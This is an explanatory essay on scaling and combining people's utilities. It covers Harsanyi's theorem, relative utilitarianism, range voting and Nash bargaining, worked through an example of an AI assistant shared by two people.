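# How to Scale and Combine Different People's Utilities: Range Normalisation, Nash Bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky Solution

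## Why can people's utilities not simply be added?

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's preferences into one decision for all of them. Social choice theory studies how a planner or a society should rank options, given what its members want. Bargaining theory studies what settlement people with conflicting interests should reach. The designers of an AI system that serves several people face the same problem, because the system needs some rule for how much each person's wishes count when they want different things.

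The numbers that decision theorists use to represent a person's preferences have no natural unit, so the total of two people's numbers depends on an arbitrary choice of units. This is a problem for the proposal to add up how much each person likes each option and choose the option with the highest total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the doctrine of maximising summed well-being back to Leibniz and credit Bentham with making it famous, though they remark that for a long time the summing part "lacked any clear foundation".

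### How gambles turn preferences into numbers

If we know only that someone likes bananas more than strawberries and strawberries more than coconuts, we can't tell whether they find strawberries nearly as good as bananas or barely better than coconuts. Decision theorists find this out by asking about lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

This fruit example comes from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. The banana gets the number 1 and the coconut 0. If you don't care whether you get a strawberry for certain or a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If a 10% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, is as good to you as the strawberry, it gets 0.1. An outcome's utility is the chance of the banana that makes you indifferent between the gamble and getting that outcome for certain. A person's utility function is the whole set of these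 numbers.

The method only works for someone whose preferences hang together. Expected utility theory spells this out in four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she finds the first at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of some third lottery into two others does not change which of the two she prefers.
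- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles everything.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who satisfies axioms of this kind behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. This follows mostly from replacing one option with another that the person considers equally good. For example, if you rate a strawberry at 0.5, you consider it as good as a gamble with equal chances of a banana and a coconut. A coin flip between a banana and a strawberry is then as good to you as a 75% chance of a banana and a 25% chance of a coconut. Its utility is therefore 0.75, the average of the banana's 1 and the strawberry's 0.5.

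But why should the banana get 1 and the coconut 0? No reason at all; they were convenient endpoints. Had we put the coconut at 20 and the banana at 70, the strawberry would have landed at 45, and the new numbers would predict every one of your choices as well as the old ones did. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the conversion:

new utility = (new top − new bottom) × old utility + new bottom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the utility function as unique "up to positive affine transformation". This means we can multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number, and add any constant to all of them, and they will still represent the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in their zero and the size of a degree, but a physicist can convert between them, whereas two people's utility functions come with no conversion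 rate.

### Ana, Ben and the shared assistant

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI assistant that must follow one policy for both of them. Policy A is Ana's favourite, policy B is Ben's, and policy M lies in between. The assistant may also choose among these policies by lottery. If Ana and Ben fail to agree, the outcome is D.

Ana's utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for M and 0 for B, so she is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Ben's utilities are 0 for A, 0.3 for M and 1 for B, so he would choose a lottery between A and B over M if it gave him more than a 30% chance of B. Both assign D a utility of 0.

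Each option gives a pair of utilities, with Ana's first: (1, 0) for A, (0.9, 0.3) for M and (0, 1) for B. If Ana and Ben make no joint choice, they get the disagreement point D, which here is (0, 0). Lotteries over these outcomes give the points in between. The feasible set contains every pair that the outcomes and lotteries can produce. On a graph, it is a solid four-sided shape with corners at D, A, M and B.

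An outcome is Pareto optimal when no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. A coin flip between A and B is not Pareto optimal. It gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, while a lottery with a 60% chance of M and a 40% chance of B gives Ana 0.54 and Ben 0.58. A, M and B are all Pareto optimal, and so is any lottery between A and M or between M and B. Pareto optimality can't settle which of these to choose, because switching from one to another makes either Ana or Ben worse off.

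So let the assistant add. The last two columns show what happens if we first multiply one person's utilities by 10.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Plain sum | Sum with Ana × 10 | Sum with Ben × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | **10** | 1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.3 | **1.2** | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **10** |

The plain sum is highest for M. If Ana's utilities are multiplied by 10, the sum is highest for A, and if Ben's are multiplied instead, it is highest for B. Both people's preferences are the same in every column. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, Ana accepts and refuses exactly the same gambles as before.

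We can work out how much slack there is. Multiply Ana's utilities by w and leave Ben's alone. Then A scores w, M scores 0.9w + 0.3, and B scores 1. M beats A as long as w is below 3, and it beats B as long as w is above 7/9. The factor w is a weight, meaning the number by which we multiply a person's utility before adding, and the whole decision turns on it. (Shifting the zero, by contrast, is harmless here. Add 100 to all of Ben's utilities and every policy's total goes up by 100.)

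Both people's utilities ran from 0 to 1 because we had put each person's worst policy at 0 and best policy at 1. This looks even-handed, but the result depends on which policies we use to set the scale. Suppose there is a policy E, not on offer, that Ana likes so much that she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of E and a 90% chance of B. If we put E at 1 on her scale, A drops to 0.1 and M to 0.09. B now has the highest sum, even though Ana's preferences among A, M and B have not changed.

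Philosophers call someone a "utility monster" if their utilities are so large that maximising the plain sum gives them nearly everything. Ana looks like one in the fourth column of numbers only because the notation changed.

Adding people's utilities requires a particular kind of comparison between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a level comparison as a judgment of whether one person is at least as well off in one situation as another person is in another. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss from a change with another's. Adding requires only unit comparisons. To choose between M and B, the assistant has to know how Ana's gain from moving to M compares with Ben's loss, but not which of them is better off overall. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that neither comparison has any meaning between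 different people. That view is hard to maintain in practice, because we often judge that a thing matters more to one friend than to another. But Arrow was right that the utility functions don't contain these comparisons, so whoever makes them has to rely on something else.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known obstacle to giving up sums altogether is a theorem about a decision-maker who acts for a group, which Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi began by granting that the naive picture of welfare, as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities, had not survived criticism from economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto. He then derived a sum anyway, from premises that do not mention adding.

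Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a modern version with three assumptions. The first is that everyone's preferences over lotteries, including the decision-maker's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The second, Strong Pareto, requires the decision-maker to find one lottery at least as good as another if everyone does, and to strictly prefer it if at least one person also strictly prefers it. The third, Independent Prospects, requires that for each person there are two lotteries that differ in value for that person and for nobody else. Ana and Ben meet this third requirement. Ben is indifferent between M and a lottery with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of A, while Ana prefers M (utility 0.9 against 0.7). Ana is indifferent between M and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, while Ben prefers M (0.3 against 0.1).

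From these assumptions it follows that the decision-maker's utility V for any lottery p has the form

V(p) = w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c

where each u is one person's utility function, each w is a positive weight, and c is a constant that affects no decision. Drop Independent Prospects and the formula survives, but the weights are no longer unique and need not all be positive. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives, closer to Harsanyi's original, the decision-maker only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, and the result is again a weighted sum plus a constant.

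The proof is less mysterious than the formula. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do it with fruit, by swapping lotteries that everyone considers equally good, and the same approach works on the assistant. Let V be the assistant's utility function and set V(D) to 0, as we may. Now compare two lotteries:

1. a 50% chance of M and a 50% chance of D;
2. a 45% chance of A, a 15% chance of B and a 40% chance of D.

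The first is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to Ana and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to Ben. The second is worth 0.45 to Ana, because A is the only part of it she values, and 0.15 to Ben, because B is the only part he values. Both people are indifferent, so by Strong Pareto the assistant has to be indifferent as well. And since the assistant obeys expected utility theory, its utility for each lottery is the average over the outcomes:

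0.5 × V(M) = 0.45 × V(A) + 0.15 × V(B)

Doubling both sides gives V(M) = 0.9 × V(A) + 0.3 × V(B), where 0.9 and 0.3 are Ana's and Ben's utilities for M. The weights on those utilities are V(A) and V(B). Strong Pareto makes both weights positive, because A is better than D for Ana and no worse for Ben, and B is better than D for Ben and no worse for Ana. The addition follows from the arithmetic of probabilities, so we didn't have to assume it.

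V(A) is how good the assistant considers it that Ana gets her favourite and Ben gets nothing, and V(B) is how good it considers the reverse. Ana and Ben disagree about which is better, and the axioms don't settle the matter. An assistant with V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 1 picks A, one with the numbers swapped picks B, and both satisfy all the axioms. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales. As Karni and Weymark point out, the weights depend on which utility functions we chose to represent people's preferences. If we double Ana's utilities, her weight halves, with no change in what the assistant does.

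There is a long-running dispute about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function need not measure well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. The sum of utilities is then higher when two people have five units of well-being each than when one has ten and the other has zero, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities would therefore favour the worse off, while a utilitarian about well-being would rank the two cases equally. I think the assistant can leave this dispute open, because both sides accept the weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and neither derives the weights from the theorem.

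If we could observe people's well-being, we could use it to set the weights on their utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if we can compare people's levels of well-being, and if two outcomes that differ only in who has which level are equally good, then we can put everyone's utilities on a common scale. An assistant that has data only on what Ana and Ben would choose can't do this, because it has no levels of well-being to compare.

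### What this means for a system that acts for many people

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to AI. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. According to the post, we had better normalise everyone's utility function and add, because an AI that does anything else can end up making a choice that is bad for every single person. (It assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences.)

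Given the axioms, this is a strong argument for the form of the rule. But the rule also needs a normalisation, which fixes the scale of each person's utility function so that different people's numbers can be combined, and we have just seen that the theorem favours no normalisation over any other. In the discussion under the post, someone raises utility monsters, and the reply is that one can multiply the monster's utilities by a small coefficient. That is possible, but the theorem doesn't determine how small the coefficient should be.

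Another commenter objects to the axioms. In their example, one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Giving either the universe for certain leaves the other worse off than fighting would, so an AI that must leave neither worse off has to prefer a 50–50 lottery to both certainties. Expected utility theory rules out that preference, because a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities and so can't exceed both of them. A defender of the theorem can reply that with equal weights the two certainties tie, which leaves the AI free to flip a coin. But the AI would be equally willing to give one agent the universe without a flip, and the other would then have a fair complaint.

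The unanimity assumption has critics too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both want a duel because each overrates his own chances. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. This problem doesn't arise for Ana and Ben, who agree on the probabilities, but users of a real system will often disagree about them.

A designer still cannot put off choosing a scale. A committee chair can leave it vague how much each person's wishes count, and often does, but software needs particular numbers to compute a total. If one user scores policies out of 10, another scores them out of 100, and the program simply adds the scores, the second user gets ten times the influence even though nobody decided she should.

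One broad approach is to fix the scales by a stated rule and then add the utilities. Relative utilitarianism does this by setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, which is how we got the plain sum of 1.2 for M. The other is to leave the scales alone and use a bargaining rule to select a fair point in the feasible set, based on each person's gain over the disagreement point. The Nash solution selects the point where the product of these gains is largest. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the selected point stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects the best point at which everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. These fractions have no units, so rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change them.

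Even in Ana and Ben's case, a bargaining rule may select one particular lottery between M and B as the fair choice, which a weighted sum cannot do. Such a lottery maximises the weighted sum only when w is exactly 7/9, and at that weight M, B and every lottery between them tie. An assistant that strictly prefers the lottery to both M and B violates expected utility theory, so its builder must be willing to give up that part of Harsanyi's assumptions.

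## What happens if each person is scaled from worst to best and the scores are added?

Relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same range. We take a person's utility for an option, subtract her utility for her worst option, and divide by the distance between her worst and her best:

scaled utility = (u − min) / (max − min)

We then add everyone's scaled utilities and choose the option with the highest total. Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the totals are still 1.2 for M and 1 each for A and B. The assistant picks M for certain. A lottery can't have a higher total, because its total is the average of its outcomes' totals, weighted by their probabilities.

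The formula removes the arbitrary units. If Ana's utilities for A, M and B had been 10, 9 and 0, or 70, 65 and 20, the formula would still have given 1, 0.9 and 0. Dividing by the range weights each person's utilities by one over her range, so nobody can become a utility monster just because her utilities are written on a larger scale.

As in the fruit example, we can read a scaled utility as the chance of getting one's favourite instead of one's least favourite. If we replaced M with a separate gamble of this kind for each person, which that person liked just as much as M, then on average 1.2 of the two people would get their favourite, compared with exactly one under A or B. Relative utilitarianism maximises this expected number.

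*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) traces this method to Arrow, who in 1951 credited it to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from a conversation. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in 1957 without naming a source, and Isbell (1959) and Schick (1971) later discussed it too. Much of the early discussion was hostile. Arrow objected that adding an option could change the ranking of the others by changing someone's best or worst option. Luce and Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over a dollar, where the scaling makes the dollar count equally for both.

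Isbell's side answered that the scaling is a decision, made for fairness, to treat everyone's best outcome as equally important to the group, and everyone's worst outcome likewise. It is not a claim about how much people enjoy their best outcomes. Uzi Segal gave the same answer in 2000. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for simpler principles that lead to this moral position.

### Giving up one of Arrow's conditions

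Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. He also wanted the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, a condition called Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, no rule meets all three conditions.

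Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's conditions, applied them to preferences over lotteries, and proved that the only rule satisfying the weakened conditions is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. The rule takes its name from this paper. They mainly changed Arrow's independence condition, dropping the part that stops the group from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another.

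The assistant's case illustrates the conflict with Arrow's condition. Suppose Ana's utility for M drops from 0.9 to 0.5, while Ben's utilities stay the same. Ana still ranks A first, M second and B last. The total for M is now 0.8, so the assistant ranks B above M, reversing its earlier ranking. But Ana still prefers M to B and Ben still prefers B to M, so Arrow's condition requires the assistant's ranking of the two to stay the same.

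Dhillon and Mertens argue that any rule that uses people's preferences to compare the strengths of those preferences must break Arrow's condition. If we know only that Ana prefers M to B and Ben prefers B to M, we can't tell which of them cares more without seeing how each compares M and B with other options. Ana's comparison of M with A showed that she had become less keen on M. She used to find M nearly as good as A, and now she finds it only halfway between A and B.

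Lotteries reveal these strengths, but that alone does not get around Arrow's theorem, because Arrow's condition forbids using the extra information. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, cite a result of Sen's that the impossibility remains even if everyone satisfies expected utility theory.

The condition still holds, but only for redundant options. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) states a version of this weaker condition. Suppose Ana and Ben both consider a fourth policy, N, exactly as good as a coin flip between A and B. If they both come to consider N exactly as good as M instead, and nothing else changes, the assistant's ranking of A, M and B must stay the same. This is a mild requirement, because N never adds a pair of utilities that the other policies and lotteries over them couldn't already produce. Policy E, which Ana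 likes ten times as much as A, is not redundant in this sense, so adding it may change the choice.

The other conditions are less controversial. Anonymity requires that the group's ranking doesn't change if people swap preferences. Dhillon and Mertens add a very weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition, but Dhillon objects that continuity has no clear ethical meaning. She replaces it with a Pareto condition for groups. If we split the population into two groups and each group's ranking places one lottery at least as high as another, the whole population's ranking should too. This would be a more attractive foundation if the proof were secure, but Börgers and Choo found errors in the version Dhillon published in 1998, and they don't know whether anyone can repair them.

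Dhillon describes her result as close to a generalisation of May's theorem, a classic argument for majority rule between two options. When there are only two options, everyone's scaled utilities are 0 and 1, so the option with the higher total is the one that more people prefer, and strength of preference has no effect. With a third option, strength of preference matters again, because people can differ over where an option falls between 0 and 1.

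### Reading the weights off a planner's choices

Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by asking what we could learn from watching a planner choose. Suppose the planner is indifferent between M and B. Moving from M to B lowers Ana's utility by 0.9 on the 0–1 scale and raises Ben's by 0.7, so the planner will give up about 1.29 units of Ana's utility for each unit of Ben's. Börgers and Choo call this the marginal rate of substitution between the two people, and they show that it equals Ben's weight divided by Ana's. Here it is 9/7, which agrees with the earlier finding that M and B tie when Ana's utilities get 7/9 of the weight of Ben's. A relative utilitarian planner always trades at a rate of 1.

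Harsanyi's theorem allows any rate, and it lets the planner change the rate whenever people's preferences change. A paternalistic planner might decide that Ana's preferences show bad taste and give them almost no weight. Another might give Ben extra weight because his wishes are so unlike everyone else's. Börgers and Choo exclude such planners by adding three axioms to a Pareto condition.

Their separability axiom requires the rate between Ana and Ben to depend only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, which excludes the extra weight for unusual people. Their invariance axiom requires the rate to stay the same when one person changes her mind about a redundant option. Together with separability, this excludes paternalism through a chain of small steps. Suppose a person's favourite is a and we want to change it to c. First we raise c until it is level with a, then we lower a. Some option stays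 at 1 and some option stays at 0 throughout, and each step changes her view of a single option. By separability, her weight can't depend on what other people want, so we can examine each step in a case where everyone else is indifferent between the options involved. In that case the option that moves is redundant, so her weight can't change. If enough preferences are possible, chains like this connect any of them to any other, so her weight is the same whatever she wants.

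An anonymity axiom then makes everyone's weight equal. The full proof needs at least three people, no two with the same preferences, and the paper constructs a suitable collection of preferences only for cases with more than six times as many options as people. The paper defends this as reasonable because there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. It shows that a planner who satisfies the axioms behaves like a relative utilitarian, but explicitly does not argue that a planner *should* satisfy them.

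### The shortest derivation

Karni and Weymark use a much simpler framework. They keep one fixed set of preferences, as Harsanyi did, and add a single axiom called Impartiality. It applies when two people disagree about a pair of lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If their opposing preferences are equally strong, measured by the difference between the two lotteries on each person's 0–1 scale, the planner must be indifferent between the lotteries.

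For Ana and Ben the derivation takes four steps:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the assistant maximises w₁ × Ana's utility + w₂ × Ben's utility, with both weights positive and both utilities on the 0–1 scale.
2. Compare A with B. Ana prefers A by 1 − 0 = 1, and Ben prefers B by 1 − 0 = 1. Their preferences conflict and are equally strong.
3. By Impartiality the assistant is indifferent between A and B. The weighted sum is w₁ for A and w₂ for B, so w₁ = w₂.
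4. Divide by the common weight. The assistant maximises the plain sum of the scaled utilities.

Harsanyi's axioms leave open how the assistant ranks Ana's favourite against Ben's, but Impartiality makes the two equally good. The title of Segal's own derivation of the rule, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, fits this step well.

Step 2 may fail when there is a third person in the house, because she may prefer one of A and B to the other. Karni and Weymark avoid this problem by assuming Independent Prospects, which means that there is one pair of lotteries that only Ana cares about and another pair that only Ben cares about. If Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's, we mix some of her worse lottery into her better one until the two strengths match. We then build two coin flips. The first gives Ana's better lottery on heads and Ben's worse one on tails, and the second gives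 Ana's worse lottery on heads and Ben's better one on tails. Ana prefers the first flip, Ben prefers the second just as strongly, and the third person is indifferent. Steps 3 and 4 then work as before, for every pair of people.

The proof is short because the axiom already contains a scale. Someone who measured Ana's strength of preference from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 1 could state the same axiom and get very unequal weights. Karni and Weymark know this, and ask why one shouldn't take the square root of one person's difference and the cube of another's. They give three reasons for using the difference in probability itself: it is a natural measure, it makes the utility of a lottery easy to compute, and it keeps two people's equal but opposing claims equal when we dilute both lotteries in the same way. They admit that all three reasons are contentious. In the end, they agree with the economist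 Lionel Robbins that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle, not a scientific finding.

Although no comparison between Ana and Ben is assumed at the start, Karni and Weymark's version introduces one through its definition of strength of preference. In Dhillon's version, she names Anonymity as the most likely source, though she thinks all the axioms contribute. Marchant's *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* shows that Anonymity alone can't fix the comparison, by describing a family of rules that treat everyone alike and add up utilities. Under one of these rules, a person's scale runs from 0 to the number of levels she distinguishes among the options. Someone who ranks all three policies differently gets a range of 3, and someone who finds two of them equally good gets a range of 2. This rule ignores people's identities but gives more weight to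 those who make finer distinctions. The invariance axiom excludes it, because a person would count for less if she came to see a redundant option as equally good as another.

Sen's objection that these utilities need not measure well-being applies to all these derivations. Together, though, they make 0–1 scaling hard to avoid if we accept Harsanyi's framework and require that neither a person's identity nor the content of her wishes affect her weight.

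### Ballots and algorithms

Range voting is a counterpart of relative utilitarianism in voting. Each voter gives every candidate a score on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In *Utilitarian voting*, Hillinger treats "range voting" and "utilitarian voting" as names for the same method, and approval voting as the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben score each policy from 0 to 10. If they give their favourite a 10, their least favourite a 0, and the remaining policy a score in proportion to their utilities, Ana gives A, M and B scores of 10, 9 and 0, and Ben gives them 0, 3 and 10. M wins with 12 points, while A and B get 10 each. These totals are the relative utilitarian sums multiplied by 10. The match depends on voters using the whole scale and scoring honestly, and a voter who wants to win may do better by exaggerating. It also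 depends on having enough scores to choose from. Under approval voting, Ana would probably approve of A and M and Ben only of B, so all three policies would tie with one vote each.

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often assume scaled utilities. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects their reasons. Some are versions of the arguments above, that the result shouldn't depend on units and that giving everyone the same total to spread over the options resembles giving everyone one vote. Another is that scaling guards against exaggeration, because if a program divides goods by adding up raw scores, a person who reports enormous numbers for every good gets them all.

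Another reason for normalising is technical, and Aziz calls it somewhat self-serving. Researchers like to prove that a simple voting rule always achieves at least some fraction of the highest possible total utility, and normalising makes such proofs possible. They call the worst-case ratio between the best total and the achieved total the rule's *distortion*. Without limits on the numbers, there is little hope of a good guarantee, because one person's utility for one option might be larger than all the other utilities combined.

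However, "normalised" often means something else in this literature. A common convention, called unit-sum, makes each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. For Ana we then divide by 1.9, and for Ben by 1.3. The choice of convention changes the assistant's decision:

| Policy | Worst-to-best scaling | Approval voting | Unit-sum scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| M | **1.2** | 1 | 0.70 |
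| B | 1 | 1 | **0.77** |

Unit-sum puts Ana at a disadvantage for liking two of the policies, because she has to divide her one unit almost evenly between A and M while Ben can put most of his on B. Both conventions sound like "one person, one vote", but they give different results in our simplest case.

Aziz adds his own justification, which requires no comparison between people. Suppose an outcome achieves a fraction α of the highest possible normalised total. Then no feasible alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody if we multiplied everyone's utility from it by α. If one were, α times its total would exceed the first outcome's total, so its full total would exceed the highest possible.

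The coin flip between A and B gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, for a total of 1 out of a possible 1.2, so α is 5/6. No policy or lottery can give both of them more than 0.6, so none can improve on the flip by more than 20% for both. This 20% limit stays the same if we multiply either person's utilities by any positive number. For a designer who distrusts comparisons between people, this may be the best practical argument for computing normalised totals. But it only shows that an outcome isn't too wasteful, and the same guarantee holds for A, which gives Ben nothing.

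### Splitting a dollar

Suppose Ana and Ben have a dollar to divide, and each values every cent equally. If Ana gets a share x, Ben gets 1 − x. Each person's worst outcome is nothing and each person's best is the whole dollar, so their scaled utilities are simply x and 1 − x. The total is

x + (1 − x) = 1

for every x. An even split scores 1, and so does giving the whole dollar to Ana. The rule objects to throwing money away, since burning ten cents brings the total down to 0.9, but it gives no reason at all to prefer 50–50 to 100–0.

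It doesn't help either if some of the money is lost on its way to one of them. If Ben receives only 10 cents of every dollar Ana gives up, his best possible outcome is 10 cents. That counts as 1 on his scale, so the scores for every division still add up to 1.

An even split can win if people are risk averse, meaning that they would take less than 50 cents for certain over a coin flip for the dollar. If each person's utility is the square root of the amount, 50–50 scores about 1.41 and 100–0 scores 1. But if both people like gambling and their utility is the square of the amount, 50–50 scores only 0.5 while 100–0 still scores 1, so the rule gives the whole dollar to one of them. The even split won in the first case because of the shape of the utility curves, not because it was fair.

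When two people differ in how cautious they are, the rule can give the more cautious person less. Suppose Ana values every cent equally and Ben's utility is the square root of the amount, so that 25 cents for certain is as good to him as a 50% chance of the dollar. The total is highest, at 1.25, when Ana gets 75 cents and Ben gets 25, because Ben gains faster than Ana from his first 25 cents and more slowly after that. Fleurbaey and Zuber criticise this pattern. Under worst-to-best scaling, a risk-averse person has priority up to some point and then loses it, and that point depends on the exact shape of the utility curves. They propose fixing everyone's scale at the poverty line instead, so that an extra dollar counts equally for everyone at that line.

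The same indifference shows up when the assistant considers compromises. We can adapt an example from Börgers and Choo to Ana and Ben. Suppose the middle policy is worth 0.52 to Ana and 0.49 to Ben. Its total is 1.01, so it beats both extremes, which total 1 each. If it were worth 0.51 to Ana, it would tie with them. At 0.50, the rule would prefer to give one person everything, although the compromise would still be worth about half of the best outcome to each.

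Tossing a coin for the dollar also scores 1, so a relative utilitarian assistant is indifferent between splitting the dollar evenly, tossing a coin for it and giving it all to Ana. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) groups relative utilitarianism with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as three ways of choosing a Pareto optimal point without comparing people's utilities. Unlike relative utilitarianism, the other two select a single division of the dollar, giving Ana and Ben 50 cents each.

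## What does Nash bargaining choose?

The Nash solution picks the outcome with the largest product of people's gains, rather than the largest sum. Suppose Ana and Ben are splitting a dollar and each values every cent equally. If Ana gets a share x, the product is x(1 − x). An even split scores 0.25, a 90–10 split scores 0.09, and giving Ana everything scores 0, although the sum is 1 in all three cases. Because the product is zero if either person gains nothing, the rule never leaves one of them with no gain when both could gain.

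In the assistant's case, D is worth 0 to both people, so their gains over the disagreement point are simply their utilities. M has a product of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while A and B have products of 0. But the assistant can do better than M with a lottery. If it chooses M with probability p and B otherwise, then

Ana's gain = 0.9p

Ben's gain = 0.3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p

product = 0.9p × (1 − 0.7p) = 0.9p − 0.63p²

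The product peaks at p = 0.9/1.26 = 5/7.

| Outcome | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| M with probability 5/7, B with probability 2/7 | 0.64 | 0.50 | **0.32** |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mixing some of A into M doesn't help, because Ben's gain shrinks faster than Ana's grows. Relative utilitarianism picked M with probability 1. Compared with that, the Nash solution gives Ana about 0.26 less and Ben 0.20 more.

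### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, such as an employer and a union, and asked how much each should expect to get. He started from this question rather than from the product. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had answered it only for two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, which means that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this. He also assumed that utilities are bounded, that the set includes its own edges, and that both people can gain something. His solution then has to satisfy four conditions:

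- **Pareto optimality:** the solution is never a point that some other feasible point beats for both people.
- **Symmetry:** if the feasible set looks the same after the two people swap places, they get equal gains.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or the zero of someone's utility function doesn't change which outcome is the solution.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** if we remove options but keep the solution and the disagreement point, the solution stays the same.

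Nash listed only three of these because his definition of utility already includes scale invariance. His IIA concerns a single chosen point as the set of options shrinks, so it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

Nash defended IIA by imagining that two people would settle on a particular bargain if they had a large set to choose from. They should then be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the other bargains, and should still settle on the same one from the smaller set. Critics have disputed this axiom a great deal. The four axioms also don't prevent an enlarged feasible set from leaving someone worse off under the Nash solution.

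### The proof

For Ana and Ben, the proof goes like this:

1. Rescale so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). That point is (9/14, 1/2), so we multiply Ana's utilities by 14/9 and Ben's by 2. A is now at (1.56, 0), M at (1.4, 0.6) and B at (0, 2), while D stays at (0, 0).
2. Draw the line on which the two utilities add up to 2. It passes through (1, 1), M and B. A and D lie below it, so the whole feasible set lies on or below the line.
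3. Forget the real options for a moment and consider the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is symmetric, so the two people must get equal gains. Pareto optimality rules out every equal point except (1, 1).
4. Return to the real feasible set. It fits inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by IIA the solution is still (1, 1).
5. Undo the rescaling. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is (9/14, 1/2).

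Step 2 works for any feasible set that meets Nash's assumptions. Suppose that, after the rescaling, some feasible point lay above the line, say (1.8, 0.4). Its product is 0.72, but a lottery with a 10% chance of that point and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would give (1.08, 0.94), with a product of about 1.015. This contradicts (1, 1) having the largest product. In general, a small enough step from (1, 1) towards any point above the line raises the product.

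Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that we still get Nash's solution if we replace the Pareto optimality axiom with one of individual rationality. This axiom requires that each person do better than they would under disagreement.

Ana and Ben's case shows why the other axioms already exclude waste. Suppose a rule picked (0.45, 0.15), halfway between D and M. If we halve every option's utilities, scale invariance requires the rule to pick (0.225, 0.075). But the half-size set fits inside the original and still contains (0.45, 0.15), so IIA requires the rule to pick (0.45, 0.15) again, which is a contradiction. A rule that always picks D avoids this contradiction, because D's utilities are zero and halving doesn't change them. We therefore still need an axiom that requires people to gain from cooperating.

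### The weights behind the product

We can also describe the Nash solution as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the solution itself. Let g₁ be Ana's gain and g₂ Ben's. If a small change adds e₁ to Ana's gain and e₂ to Ben's, the product grows by about g₂e₁ + g₁e₂. As a fraction of the product, that is

e₁/g₁ + e₂/g₂

Nash bargaining weights a small change in each person's utility by 1/gain, so the change counts as a fraction of what that person has already gained. At the solution, no feasible change makes the weighted sum of people's utility changes positive.

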